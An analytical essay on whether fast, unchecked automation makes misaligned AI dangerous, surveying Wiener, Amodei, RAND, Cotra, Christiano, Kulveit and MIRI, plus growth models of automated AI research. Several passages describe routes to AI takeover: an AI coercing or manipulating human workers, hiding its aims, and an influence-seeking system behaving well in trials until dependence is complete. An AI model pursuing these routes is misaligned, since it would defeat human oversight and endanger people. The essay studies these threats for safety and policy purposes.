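# Does fast, unchecked automation make a misaligned AI dangerous?

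## The claim and the terms it uses

A long-running argument about automation holds that a machine with the wrong aim becomes dangerous once it works faster than people can check it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made an early version of this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960. Wiener (1960) thought machines could be dangerous without being cleverer than people, because they were already much faster at a limited range of tasks. People might not understand what a machine had been doing until long after it had finished, when criticism could no longer change anything. He compared them to a driver who reacts after the car has hit the wall. He concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

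On this account, a machine does serious harm only if its purpose is wrong and no one can stop it in time. Wiener added that the power to stop a machine is useless without the information needed to know when to use it. Similarly, a patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and still be unable to stand, because he can't sense the position of his limbs.

Wiener's main example of a machine slipping out of its maker's control was a checkers program at IBM. It learned from the record of its games, and after ten to twenty hours of play it could beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel. Samuel replied in *Science* in September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes his main argument, which is that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that the intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by the programmer's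 rules. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter on past alarms about technology, quotes the same passage with the words "Wiener to the contrary" included. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in comments he drafted for a mathematician in Pittsburgh, still found Wiener's fears largely unjustified and complained that people who shared them blamed the computer for human failings.

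Samuel was right that the machine has no ill will, but Wiener's argument does not depend on ill will. Wiener was describing the trouble with subsidiary intentions, the steps a machine derives from its instructions and carries out before anyone has looked at them. Samuel's reply settles who is to blame for a bad result, but not whether anyone would notice in time.

The claim's present form comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI models more capable, and gave two reasons. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI models increasingly help to build their successors. He wrote that this, left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control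 the results. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools). The attack did minimal damage, but he thinks a more capable swarm with a similar degree of misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. This is the worry of one well-placed person, and he presents it as a worry rather than a measured forecast.

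Of the two reasons, automated research concerns how fast capability grows, and the swarm argument concerns how much capability a misaligned system has. A very capable swarm would be just as dangerous in 2036 as in 2027, unless people had used the years in between to prepare. Amodei accepts this. He thinks the pause that some people proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He asks for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capability without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

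### What makes an AI misaligned

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Wiener's bottle factory is a simple example. An owner programs an automatic factory to make as many bottles as possible. He goes bankrupt on stock he cannot sell, because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. The factory works as programmed, but the owner specified bottles when he wanted profit.

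Suppose the factory makes 10,000 unsaleable bottles a day. An owner who counts the stock every evening loses one day's output, while an owner who first looks after six months has about 1.8 million unsaleable bottles. The aim is equally wrong in both cases, but the damage differs because it equals the rate of production multiplied by the delay before someone intervenes. Doubling the speed of the line therefore doubles the loss, and halving the delay cancels that increase.

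The arithmetic would not hold for a system that acted to lengthen the delay, say by hiding bottles from the owner. Much of the dispute about loss of control is over whether an AI system would do such a thing, and why. Loss of control is the state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system. In the claim, "dangerous" covers everything from harmful accidents to loss of control.

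Misalignment does not require hostility or consciousness. This is the central thesis of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), a paper on how AI could contribute to catastrophe. The paper also distinguishes misalignment from misuse, in which a system does exactly what a malicious user wants. A model that helps a criminal on request may be very dangerous, but it has followed its user's aims, so the claim about misaligned AI does not cover it.

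### Automation of what?

People who warn about fast automation often mean different things by it. One meaning is the automation of AI research, which is using AI models to build better ones. This can lead to recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each model helps to build a more capable successor. The loop is full when no human takes part. This kind of automation changes how soon the next, less familiar model arrives. Amodei's worry about the pace of progress concerns this kind.

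Automating production and infrastructure means handing factories, power, transport, water or communications to AI systems. This matters even if the models do not improve, because it changes what a misaligned system can reach. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two ways the damage could spread. If many services share one automated component, a single weakness can make them all fail under the same conditions. A failure in one service can also bring down another that depends on it. They add that neither would by itself amount to a permanent catastrophe, because the outcome also depends on how long the disruption lasts and what alternatives people have.

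Automating decisions is a separate matter. A bank can let software approve its loans, and an army can let software propose its targets, while a person still signs the form. This removes the point at which someone could have said no. It may also shorten the time for judgement. Sienicki and Sienicki give the example of military systems, where some uses of automation could leave less time to verify a warning before someone acts on it.

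These can occur separately. A laboratory could automate most of its research and keep every model off the public internet, while a hospital could hand its scheduling to a three-year-old model. Evidence about one does not carry over to another without further argument. A study showing that AI speeds up AI research is little evidence of whether power grids have become easier to disrupt, and a stock-market crash caused by trading software is evidence about automated decisions but not about how quickly models improve. The most worrying scenarios combine all three, with new models arriving quickly and going straight into systems that act on the world without anyone's approval.

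### "Rapid" and "unchecked"

In the sense the claim needs, whether progress is rapid depends on how it compares with response time, the time people need to assess a new capability and put adequate safeguards in place. No fixed number of months therefore counts as rapid. Wiener made the same point about machines and their operators when he traced the danger to the two working on different time scales.

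Response time also depends on who is responding. An engineer may be able to withdraw a model's network access within minutes, while testing a new model properly can take weeks and passing a law can take years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A company's security team may be able to keep up with progress that is too fast for a parliament.

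A check is anything that can detect or stop a bad action by an AI before it does harm, such as a test, a monitor, a human approval or a legal power to block. Automation is unchecked when no working check applies to it. Sienicki and Sienicki count a human reviewer as a real check only if the reviewer has good evidence, enough time to study it, the authority to intervene and a practical way to change what happens. Someone who clicks "approve" on a thousand actions an hour is barely a check. A hard limit on what an agent may spend can be more effective than a tired reviewer, so "unchecked" does not mean "without humans".

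Sienicki and Sienicki put the timing problem, which they call control lag, into an inequality:

τ(capability) < τ(response)

The left side is the typical interval between consequential changes to the AI systems in use, and the right side is the time needed to assess those changes and respond adequately. Suppose a company makes a consequential change to its system every two months and needs three months to assess and safeguard each one. It makes six changes a year, but a team that handles them one at a time can finish only four, so the backlog grows by two a year.

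The claim is often stated without the paper's caveat that the inequality alone does not show that safeguards are failing. Existing restrictions may already cover a change, a company can hold back a release until the response is ready, and a series of small changes may matter less than one large one. Ordinary websites change many times a week, faster than anyone could audit them thoroughly, and usually nothing terrible happens.

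The inequality also does not show that the gap between capability and control is widening. Sienicki and Sienicki define that gap as the consequential capability of AI systems minus the combined capacity of people, institutions and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. By this definition, the gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control, but the definition is not evidence that this is happening. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that nobody has a common scale on which to measure both. Even with such a scale, a widening gap could stay within a safe margin for some time, and a constant or shrinking gap could already be unsafe. The timing condition is best used to ask how often a particular company or system changes, how long an adequate response takes, and what happens in the meantime.

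### Three readings of the claim

"Fast, unchecked automation makes a misaligned AI dangerous" can mean at least three things, and they have different consequences for policy.

The claim may mean that such automation is necessary for the danger. On this reading, a misaligned AI stays harmless as long as people move slowly enough and keep working checks, and slowing down would be a complete remedy. One clear counterexample would refute this reading: a misaligned AI that did severe harm even though its developers had moved slowly and their checks met every reasonable standard. Examples would be a system that behaved well through years of patient testing and badly afterwards, or a society that handed its affairs to AI in small, well-considered steps and then found that it could not take them back.

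If we call a check "working" only when no harm gets past it, then any disaster means the checks were not working, and the necessary reading becomes true by definition. We can test that reading only if we judge the checks beforehand, by standards such as the evidence, time, authority and means of intervention the reviewer has.

A different reading is that fast, unchecked automation is sufficient to make any misaligned AI dangerous. A misaligned system that ran quickly and without working checks, but was never likely to cause serious harm, would count against this. The bottle factory is close to such a case, since it can ruin only its owner. Capability and access matter too. Sienicki and Sienicki name several properties that could together make an autonomous system hazardous, including the ability to operate across domains and to use external tools, and they deny that even the combination is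 sufficient for catastrophe. The sufficient reading is therefore too strong as a general statement. A version restricted to systems far more capable than today's is harder to dismiss, but also much harder to test. One case in which harm was avoided by luck would not refute it either, because a dangerous system need not cause harm every time.

On the remaining reading, fast, unchecked automation is a multiplier, meaning that it makes serious harm more likely or larger for a given degree of misalignment. Amodei's swarm argument is similar, except that he holds misalignment fixed and raises capability. A test of this reading would keep the model and its aims the same and vary its speed, its freedom and the checks on it. If the harm stayed the same, the reading would be wrong for that setting. It would also count against the reading if slowing down made matters worse, for example because the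 work moved to less careful developers. "Multiplier" is meant loosely here. Sienicki and Sienicki caution against multiplying capability, autonomy and access together in one universal formula, because different routes to harm depend on different factors.

The multiplier reading is the most modest of the three and probably the most useful. Under it, a slow and careful developer could still build something dangerous, and a fast one could avoid harm. The case for slowing down then depends on how much a delay would lower the risk, since a small reduction may not justify postponing medical and economic benefits.

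The evidence on these readings varies widely in quality. Arguments and mathematical models show what would follow from their assumptions. Experiments can vary the checks on a model directly, but usually in artificial settings. Real incidents show what happens in actual use, but they lack a comparison group. Automation failures in markets and aircraft provide a longer record, but they involve less capable machines. Past slowdowns and existing rules show what people have managed to slow or restrict. Surveys record what experts and the public believe, which is weaker evidence about what AI systems will do.

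## Arguments about how a misaligned AI could gain power

Every AI system runs on chips that people make and on electricity from power stations that people maintain. Anyone who argues that a misaligned AI could take power has to explain how it would escape this dependence, or why the dependence would not stop it.

### Doing without people

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, describes a project he led in which he, an engineer and a mathematician tried to work out how AI could kill everyone. The team were sceptics, and started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, but not whether it would ever try.

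Researchers concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. A combination of pathogens might be almost completely lethal, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The researchers also found climate change to be a plausible route to extinction, because a few hundred megatons of certain industrial gases, much more potent than carbon dioxide, would make the whole planet uninhabitable.

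Vermeer's team concluded that the AI would fail in any of these scenarios unless it had all four of the following: the objective of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without human support. It would need the last because killing the final survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally, but he rejects shutting down AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits.

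Automation most directly helps an AI meet two of these conditions, control of physical systems and survival without people. Speed is not one of the conditions, so a society that took fifty years to put AI in charge of its chemical plants and robots in charge of repairs would meet the same physical conditions as one that took five. The extra years would help only if people used them to discover the AI's objective or to catch it hiding something. The conditions also apply only to extinction, and an AI could take control of a society without killing its members.

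Robots are the obvious way for an AI to meet the physical conditions. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND raises the possibility that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries", though it expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most contexts.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defined more precisely what it would mean for AIs to survive without people. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she described a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with the chips, power supply and robots they need, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to use robots to maintain power stations and buildings just to keep running. To grow, they would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips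 and build new data centres. Cotra says today's systems clearly cannot do this.

Cotra's milestone depends on how far people have actually automated the industries that AI needs, as well as on what AI can do. If AI could run a power station but people still did the physical work there, the AIs might lose their electricity soon after the people died. Cotra expects people to automate these industries quickly once they can, because automation would make chip production faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

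Cotra adds the caveat that AI systems might take over the world while they still needed people for some physical tasks, since they could manipulate or coerce those people. An AI that depends on human labour has a reason to keep people alive, but not to leave them in charge.

### How soon could industry stop needing people?

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance of one within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

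Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, disagree mainly about robots. Lee's main example is Starship, a company whose delivery robots he saw working well on a university campus six years earlier. He had written that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee suspects the cause is some mixture of engineering, maintenance and thin profits. Even a clever robot is not much use if it needs a new elbow motor every week. He makes a similar point about Waymo's driverless taxis, which work but will take years to replace most other taxis. Cotra replies that thousands of humanoid robots already exist, and that they mostly lack good control, which AI progress would supply.

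Lee also points to tacit knowledge, which workers have but nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Cotra expects AI systems either to acquire such knowledge beforehand, because companies will profit from training them on it, or to work it out by trial and error.

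An AI's self-sufficiency is a matter of degree. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people, and she wants someone to measure how that number changes. If it fell to a few thousand or a few hundred, an AI could get by with a small group of coerced people or willing helpers. Lee doubts that it will fall so far, because the remaining jobs are scattered over the world. For example, somebody has to be at a mine in Chile when a machine jams. But he accepts that an AI could in theory run a society in which people wore cameras and followed instructions through earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they would refuse.

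*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI can do people's work at a competitive cost and can also operate robots. He uses the US government's 2017 figures on what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate the fastest rate at which those industries could expand if machines did all the labour. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy makes, because new factories would be useless without workers. An economy that could build machines to do the work could reinvest much more.

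Binder finds that an automated economy would double every 20 months even if it reinvested only half its output, growing to eight times its size in five years. Growth would be slower at first because few autonomous robots exist today. For example, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Binder thinks regulation would slow this growth but not stop it, because any country that allowed the robots would become vastly richer than its neighbours.

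The calculation shows how fast an automated economy could copy itself. It is weaker evidence about when robots will be good enough, which is what Lee doubts. Binder does not discuss misaligned AI, but he says that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twenty-fold before it needed more workers. By the same arithmetic, if they had to do one task in a hundred, as Lee thinks likely for many jobs, it could grow a hundred-fold. In both cases the larger economy would still stop without its human workers, so for an AI that wanted to do without people, the last few percent of tasks would matter more than the doubling time. Binder expects people to have automated those tasks too by the time the economy had grown that much.

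### Handing over decisions

An AI could gain power without replacing every worker if people had already handed decisions over to it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control this way without a sudden jump in capability or any AI plotting to seize power.

The argument begins with why economies and governments serve people at all. People steer these institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the institutions cannot function without human work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the economy, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to pay for labour. If AI did the work instead, people would lose their wages and much of their influence as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care what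 its citizens thought. A company that profited from replacing its staff could then lobby for laws that let it replace more.

People might be comfortable for much of this process. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay wealthy while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. In a worse outcome they describe, AI-run industry outbids people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this, and they think making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

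The argument therefore only partly concerns misaligned AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a literature review, classifies such dangers separately, as systemic risks, which do not require any single AI system to behave badly. A misaligned AI would, however, gain power more easily in a society that had already given up its means of resistance.

Six years earlier, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a similar scenario with misaligned AI in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts from the fact that it is easier to train a system on what people can measure than on what they want. A police force might train AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safe, and the AI might learn to suppress complaints and hide failures. For a while, people could notice such problems and correct the measures. As the systems grew more complex, the corrections would also have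 to be automated, and that automation would again pursue something measurable.

Christiano's second concern is that training might produce systems that seek influence. Such a system would do well in training, because performing well is a good way to be given more to do. Early on, it would make itself useful and look harmless. Its incentives would change once society relied so heavily on automation that people could not recover if many systems failed together. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems. He also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders find that nobody and nothing carries out their order, and that their response depends on the same machinery.

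In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano gave the example of delegating work to 100 billion AI workers. He argued that people could not then reverse the decision, because the workers would be collectively more powerful than humans, and almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that did not want it reversed.

All of this depends on delegation passing a point of no return before people stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace a system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A town that hires a contractor to run its water supply has delegated something vital, but it can usually replace the contractor. Anyone making the argument has to explain why society would lose the ability to replace its AI systems.

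Kulveit and colleagues think competition would remove human oversight. A company that insisted on strict oversight would be slower and more expensive than its rivals, and would lose business to them. Christiano makes the same argument about states. Some might slow automation, but they would fall behind economically and militarily.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that this leaves out most of politics. He says Kulveit and colleagues consider only the feedback that makes matters worse, and describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People react to what they believe is happening, whether or not they are right. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money, and fear of AI could likewise produce a political movement long before AI had replaced anyone. Jedlička expects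 conflict, reversals and sudden changes of course, and does not conclude that things will go well. He thinks the most serious disruption might come from people's anticipation of advanced AI.

The objection is a good reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but a weaker reason to doubt that it is possible, because Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance and argue that competitors will defeat it. Jedlička says that his historical analogies are mainly illustrative, so they cannot settle whether resistance would succeed. Slower automation could strengthen or weaken resistance, since it would give opponents longer to organise but also give everyone longer to get used to each step.

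### An AI that builds its own means

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think the focus on factories and institutions misses the main danger. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. They argue that if anyone builds it "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone will die. In their view, a misaligned superintelligence could build its own means of acting on the world without waiting for people to automate industry, so it would be fatal whether automation had been fast or slow.

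Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also at MIRI, summarise the case for expecting misalignment in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. An automated process shapes a modern AI model's behaviour by adjusting hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can read a goal off those numbers or set one by hand. Current models sometimes cheat at tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only at levels of capability where humanity could not recover from a mistake. A superintelligence might then kill people deliberately, for example to stop them building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

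The step from intelligence to physical power is the hardest to assess. In her discussion with Lee, Cotra suggests that superintelligent systems in a data centre might direct people and robots in laboratory research until they had developed tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves. These machines could replace the whole industrial chain of mines, factories and humanoid robots. Lee grants that enough smart AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades. Even this route seems to start in laboratories that people own, with experiments that people help carry out, so a check could in principle interrupt it. Someone who agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence could choose experiments whose purpose no reviewer would recognise.

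Today's evidence supports the argument only in part. Some models cheat and lie, which shows that training does not reliably produce the intended aims. But it does not show that a much more capable model would try to take over or would succeed, and nobody can safely test those steps at full scale. Scher and colleagues think a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable and would justify a halt, so their argument does not require certainty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), another paper from MIRI, likewise finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe on every path it considers except one, in which countries build the capacity to halt dangerous AI work and then use it.

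Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence for as long as it takes to solve alignment, possibly for decades. They think a delay helps if researchers use it to work on alignment before anyone builds the system, but that building the same system more slowly, with the same poor understanding, would only postpone the disaster.

### Slow adoption and safety at deployment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take nearly the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy, which they argue will take decades because people, organisations and laws change slowly. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric motors that already worked. Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm.

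Narayanan and Kapoor also think safety depends mainly on deployment. The same model may be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, so nobody can judge its safety by looking at the model alone. An organisation will normally test a system on minor work before trusting it with anything important, so it would notice that a system badly misunderstood its instructions while the damage was still small. They recommend familiar engineering measures, such as audits, monitoring and limited permissions, and regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative.

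Lee's delivery robots fit this picture of slow adoption, although he makes a separate argument about the physical world. The AI industry fits it less well. Cotra points out that AI companies are lightly regulated, keen on new technology, and already automating their own research as aggressively as they can. Binder adds that people have adopted generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet. AI companies could therefore adopt AI quickly even if hospitals adopt it slowly.

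A trial on minor work would catch an incompetent system and many misaligned ones, but it would miss an influence-seeking system of the kind Christiano describes if that system behaved well to get more important work, since the trial rewards good behaviour. Christiano adds that if progress were fast enough, the trouble might occur inside an AI laboratory before most of the world had adopted the system. In that case, checks at hospitals and banks would come too late.

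Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kulveit and colleagues that change may be gradual, but they think this gives institutions time to correct mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions may lose the ability and the incentive to correct them along the way. Which of them is right depends on whether people notice the loss of control while they can still reverse it, and the speed of adoption alone does not determine that.

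### The same misaligned system in four settings

Suppose an AI system plans maintenance and fuel purchases for electricity companies, and training has unintentionally given it the aim of keeping control over those decisions. Forty companies adopt it, either within one year or over twenty years. Reviewers are well equipped to stop a bad decision in the checked settings but not in the unchecked ones.

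None of these authors made this comparison, so the entries below are inferences from their arguments. The entries for Yudkowsky and Soares assume the system is superintelligent.

| | Fast, checked | Fast, unchecked | Slow, checked | Slow, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Fatal | Fatal | Fatal | Fatal |
| Christiano | Serious risk if the checks are automated too | Highest risk | Lower risk, still worrying | Gradual loss of control |
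| Kulveit and colleagues | Harm if the checks cover only single systems | Harm | Harm if the checks cover only single systems | Harm |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Little harm | Dangerous, but unlikely to happen | Little harm | Accidents that people have time to correct |

Automation can be both fast and checked, but this is expensive. If one team needs three months to review an installation, it can review four a year. That team could easily review forty installations spread over twenty years, at two a year. Reviewing all forty in one year would take ten teams, which a rich company could pay for.

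Hiring more people does not help, however, with faults that take time to appear. If the system's purchases look sensible for two years and only then leave the companies dependent on it, ten teams working for three months will all miss the problem. A slow rollout would reveal it at the first few companies. But if the system were deliberately waiting until every company depended on it, even a slow rollout might reveal nothing. This is why Christiano remains worried even when people have several years to prepare.

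If the danger requires automation to be both fast and unchecked, slow automation should be safe with or without checks. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect harm from slow, unchecked automation. If they are right, speed is not necessary, though a lack of checks might still be. Only Yudkowsky and Soares clearly expect disaster when automation is slow and the checks are good. Kulveit and colleagues expect it there only if reviewers watch each system separately and nobody watches how dependent the companies have become, and one could fairly call that an incomplete check. The argument that speed is unnecessary is therefore stronger than the argument that a lack of checks is unnecessary.

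RAND's conditions are evidence that fast, unchecked automation would not be enough for a misaligned AI to cause extinction. Even if forty companies handed over their purchasing to an AI system in a year, with no checks, it would still lack most of what it needed to kill everyone. It could, however, cause long power cuts, which might kill many people.

The multiplier reading fits more of these views. Christiano almost states it when he writes that the problems are worse if progress is relatively fast. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept it too, since a fast rollout would remove the trial period they rely on. Cotra's account provides a physical mechanism, because each task that people automate reduces the number of people an AI would have to persuade or coerce. Yudkowsky and Soares are the exception, because they expect a misaligned superintelligence to lead to the same outcome in all four settings,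 even with a slower rollout.

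## Automated AI research: growth models and measured speed

The superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares fear does not exist yet, and one proposed way of building it quickly is to let AI systems do the research. The British mathematician I. J. Good described this idea in 1965. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design even better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

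Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote this sentence and disagree with the word "unquestionably". A better machine may find improvements faster, but the remaining improvements may also be harder to find, or the research may run short of something intelligence cannot supply, such as chips. Automating all of AI research does not guarantee a self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as AI improving faster and faster without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. It also does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, which in their stricter sense means capability becoming infinite within a finite time.

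### A loop that can speed up or fizzle out

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, explained the mechanism with an example in a 2023 talk at Anthropic. In his example, one AI researcher writes three papers in three months. The papers double the efficiency of its own software, so the same chips can now run two such researchers. The next doubling is harder and takes four papers, but two researchers can write four papers in two months. Progress has sped up even though discoveries have become harder. If that doubling had taken eight papers instead, the two researchers would have needed four months, and progress would have slowed.

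Growth models express this with r, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. "Software" here covers algorithms, training data, prompting methods and every other source of AI progress except additional compute. An improvement counts as one doubling if it is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips.

Suppose that AI does all the research, compute stays fixed and r stays constant. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one. But there are also twice as many AI researchers to do it, so we divide by two to get the time:

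time for next doubling = time for previous doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling is quicker than the last if r is above 1, and slower if r is below 1. Davidson's four-paper case corresponds to an r of about 2.4, and his eight-paper case to about 0.7.

Davidson and Houlden (2025) use a slightly more complicated version in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published by the research organisation Forethought. They multiply the exponent by a number p, because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way and extra researchers are less useful when they must share the same chips. Their middle assumptions imply that p is about 0.3. The table shows how long ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took three months.

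| r | Tenth doubling, simplest version | All ten doublings, simplest version | All ten doublings, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 month | 19 months | 26 months |
| 1 | 3 months | 30 months | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 43 months | 160 months | 46 months |

In the simplest version, a modest disagreement about r makes the difference between 1.5 years and more than 13 years. The disagreement matters much less when p is 0.3, because successive doublings then get shorter or longer more gradually.

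At r = 1.2, the simplest formula also gives the absurd result that doublings become so short that infinitely many fit into about 27 months. Davidson and Houlden avoid this by assuming that software efficiency has a ceiling, somewhere between a million and ten quadrillion times its level when AI first automates the research. They let r fall steadily to zero as software approaches the ceiling, so even a loop that accelerates at first eventually slows down.

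Davidson and Houlden think software has recently taken roughly three months to double, and they expect full automation to shorten this immediately. In their scenario, a company replaces every researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. They estimate that software would improve only about eight times as fast (range 2 to 32), because the company would have no more chips for experiments than before.

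Dividing the simplest figures by eight gives a little over two months for ten doublings at r = 1.2, and 20 months at r = 0.7. Progress slows over time at r = 0.7, but a thousandfold improvement in 20 months could still be much too fast for a parliament to respond to, and perhaps for a safety team. A large enough jump in speed at the start could therefore make the pace dangerous even if the loop doesn't accelerate.

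Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that such a loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they have little faith in the specific numbers. They assume that nobody pauses the research to understand what is happening, check that it is safe or assess the legal risk. Their forecast therefore applies to unchecked automation and doesn't estimate how much a company could slow the loop if it wanted to.

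### How large is r?

Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of r is 1.2. They reached it by making several adjustments to 1.4, which the research institute Epoch AI estimated from the history of computer vision. Each time the number of researchers doubled, the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled 1.4 times.

Davidson and Houlden double the estimate to 2.8 because more efficient training also lets a company build a more capable model with the same chips. Improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning, raise it to about 4. They then reduce it to 3 because researchers in their scenario no longer get more compute for experiments each year. They reduce it again to 1.7 because some past progress came from trying ideas on larger hardware for the first time, and the hardware in their scenario stays the same size. They also expect discoveries to become harder to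 make by about 2030, which lowers the estimate to 1.2.

Several of these adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1. The doubling for cleverer models, for instance, rests on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, r would be about 0.6, and the loop would slow down from the start. To reflect the uncertainty, Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which puts the chance that r is above 1 at about 60 percent.

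Cunningham and colleagues estimate a similar quantity more simply, by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In the figures they use, both have been roughly tripling every year, so the ratio is about 1. That is almost exactly the threshold between AI research speeding up and slowing down, so nobody can say with much confidence which would happen.

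### Experiments need chips

In his 2023 talk, Davidson considered three objections to very fast software progress. The first is that discoveries get harder, which r already accounts for. Another is that a company has to retrain its models from scratch to use new algorithms, which can take months. He replied that a company with a 10,000-fold efficiency gain could train for one month instead of three and still keep a gain of more than 3,000-fold. Many improvements need no retraining.

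Davidson thought the strongest objection was that AI research depends on large experiments. Even a million brilliant researchers would achieve little if they were all waiting for the same chips. He thought they could partly get around this by catching bugs before an experiment began, stopping it as soon as the answer was clear and learning more from the results. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett were more sceptical in a 2025 essay. Davidson and Houlden summarise them as doubting that the loop would last beyond about a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

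In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute labour for compute in research. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, but if it is below 1, the available compute eventually limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. In that second case, an intelligence explosion would require new ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improved. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because if it were true, human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves.

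The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper over this period while researchers' wages rose. If a company responds by shifting its spending heavily towards compute, that suggests it can substitute compute for researchers.

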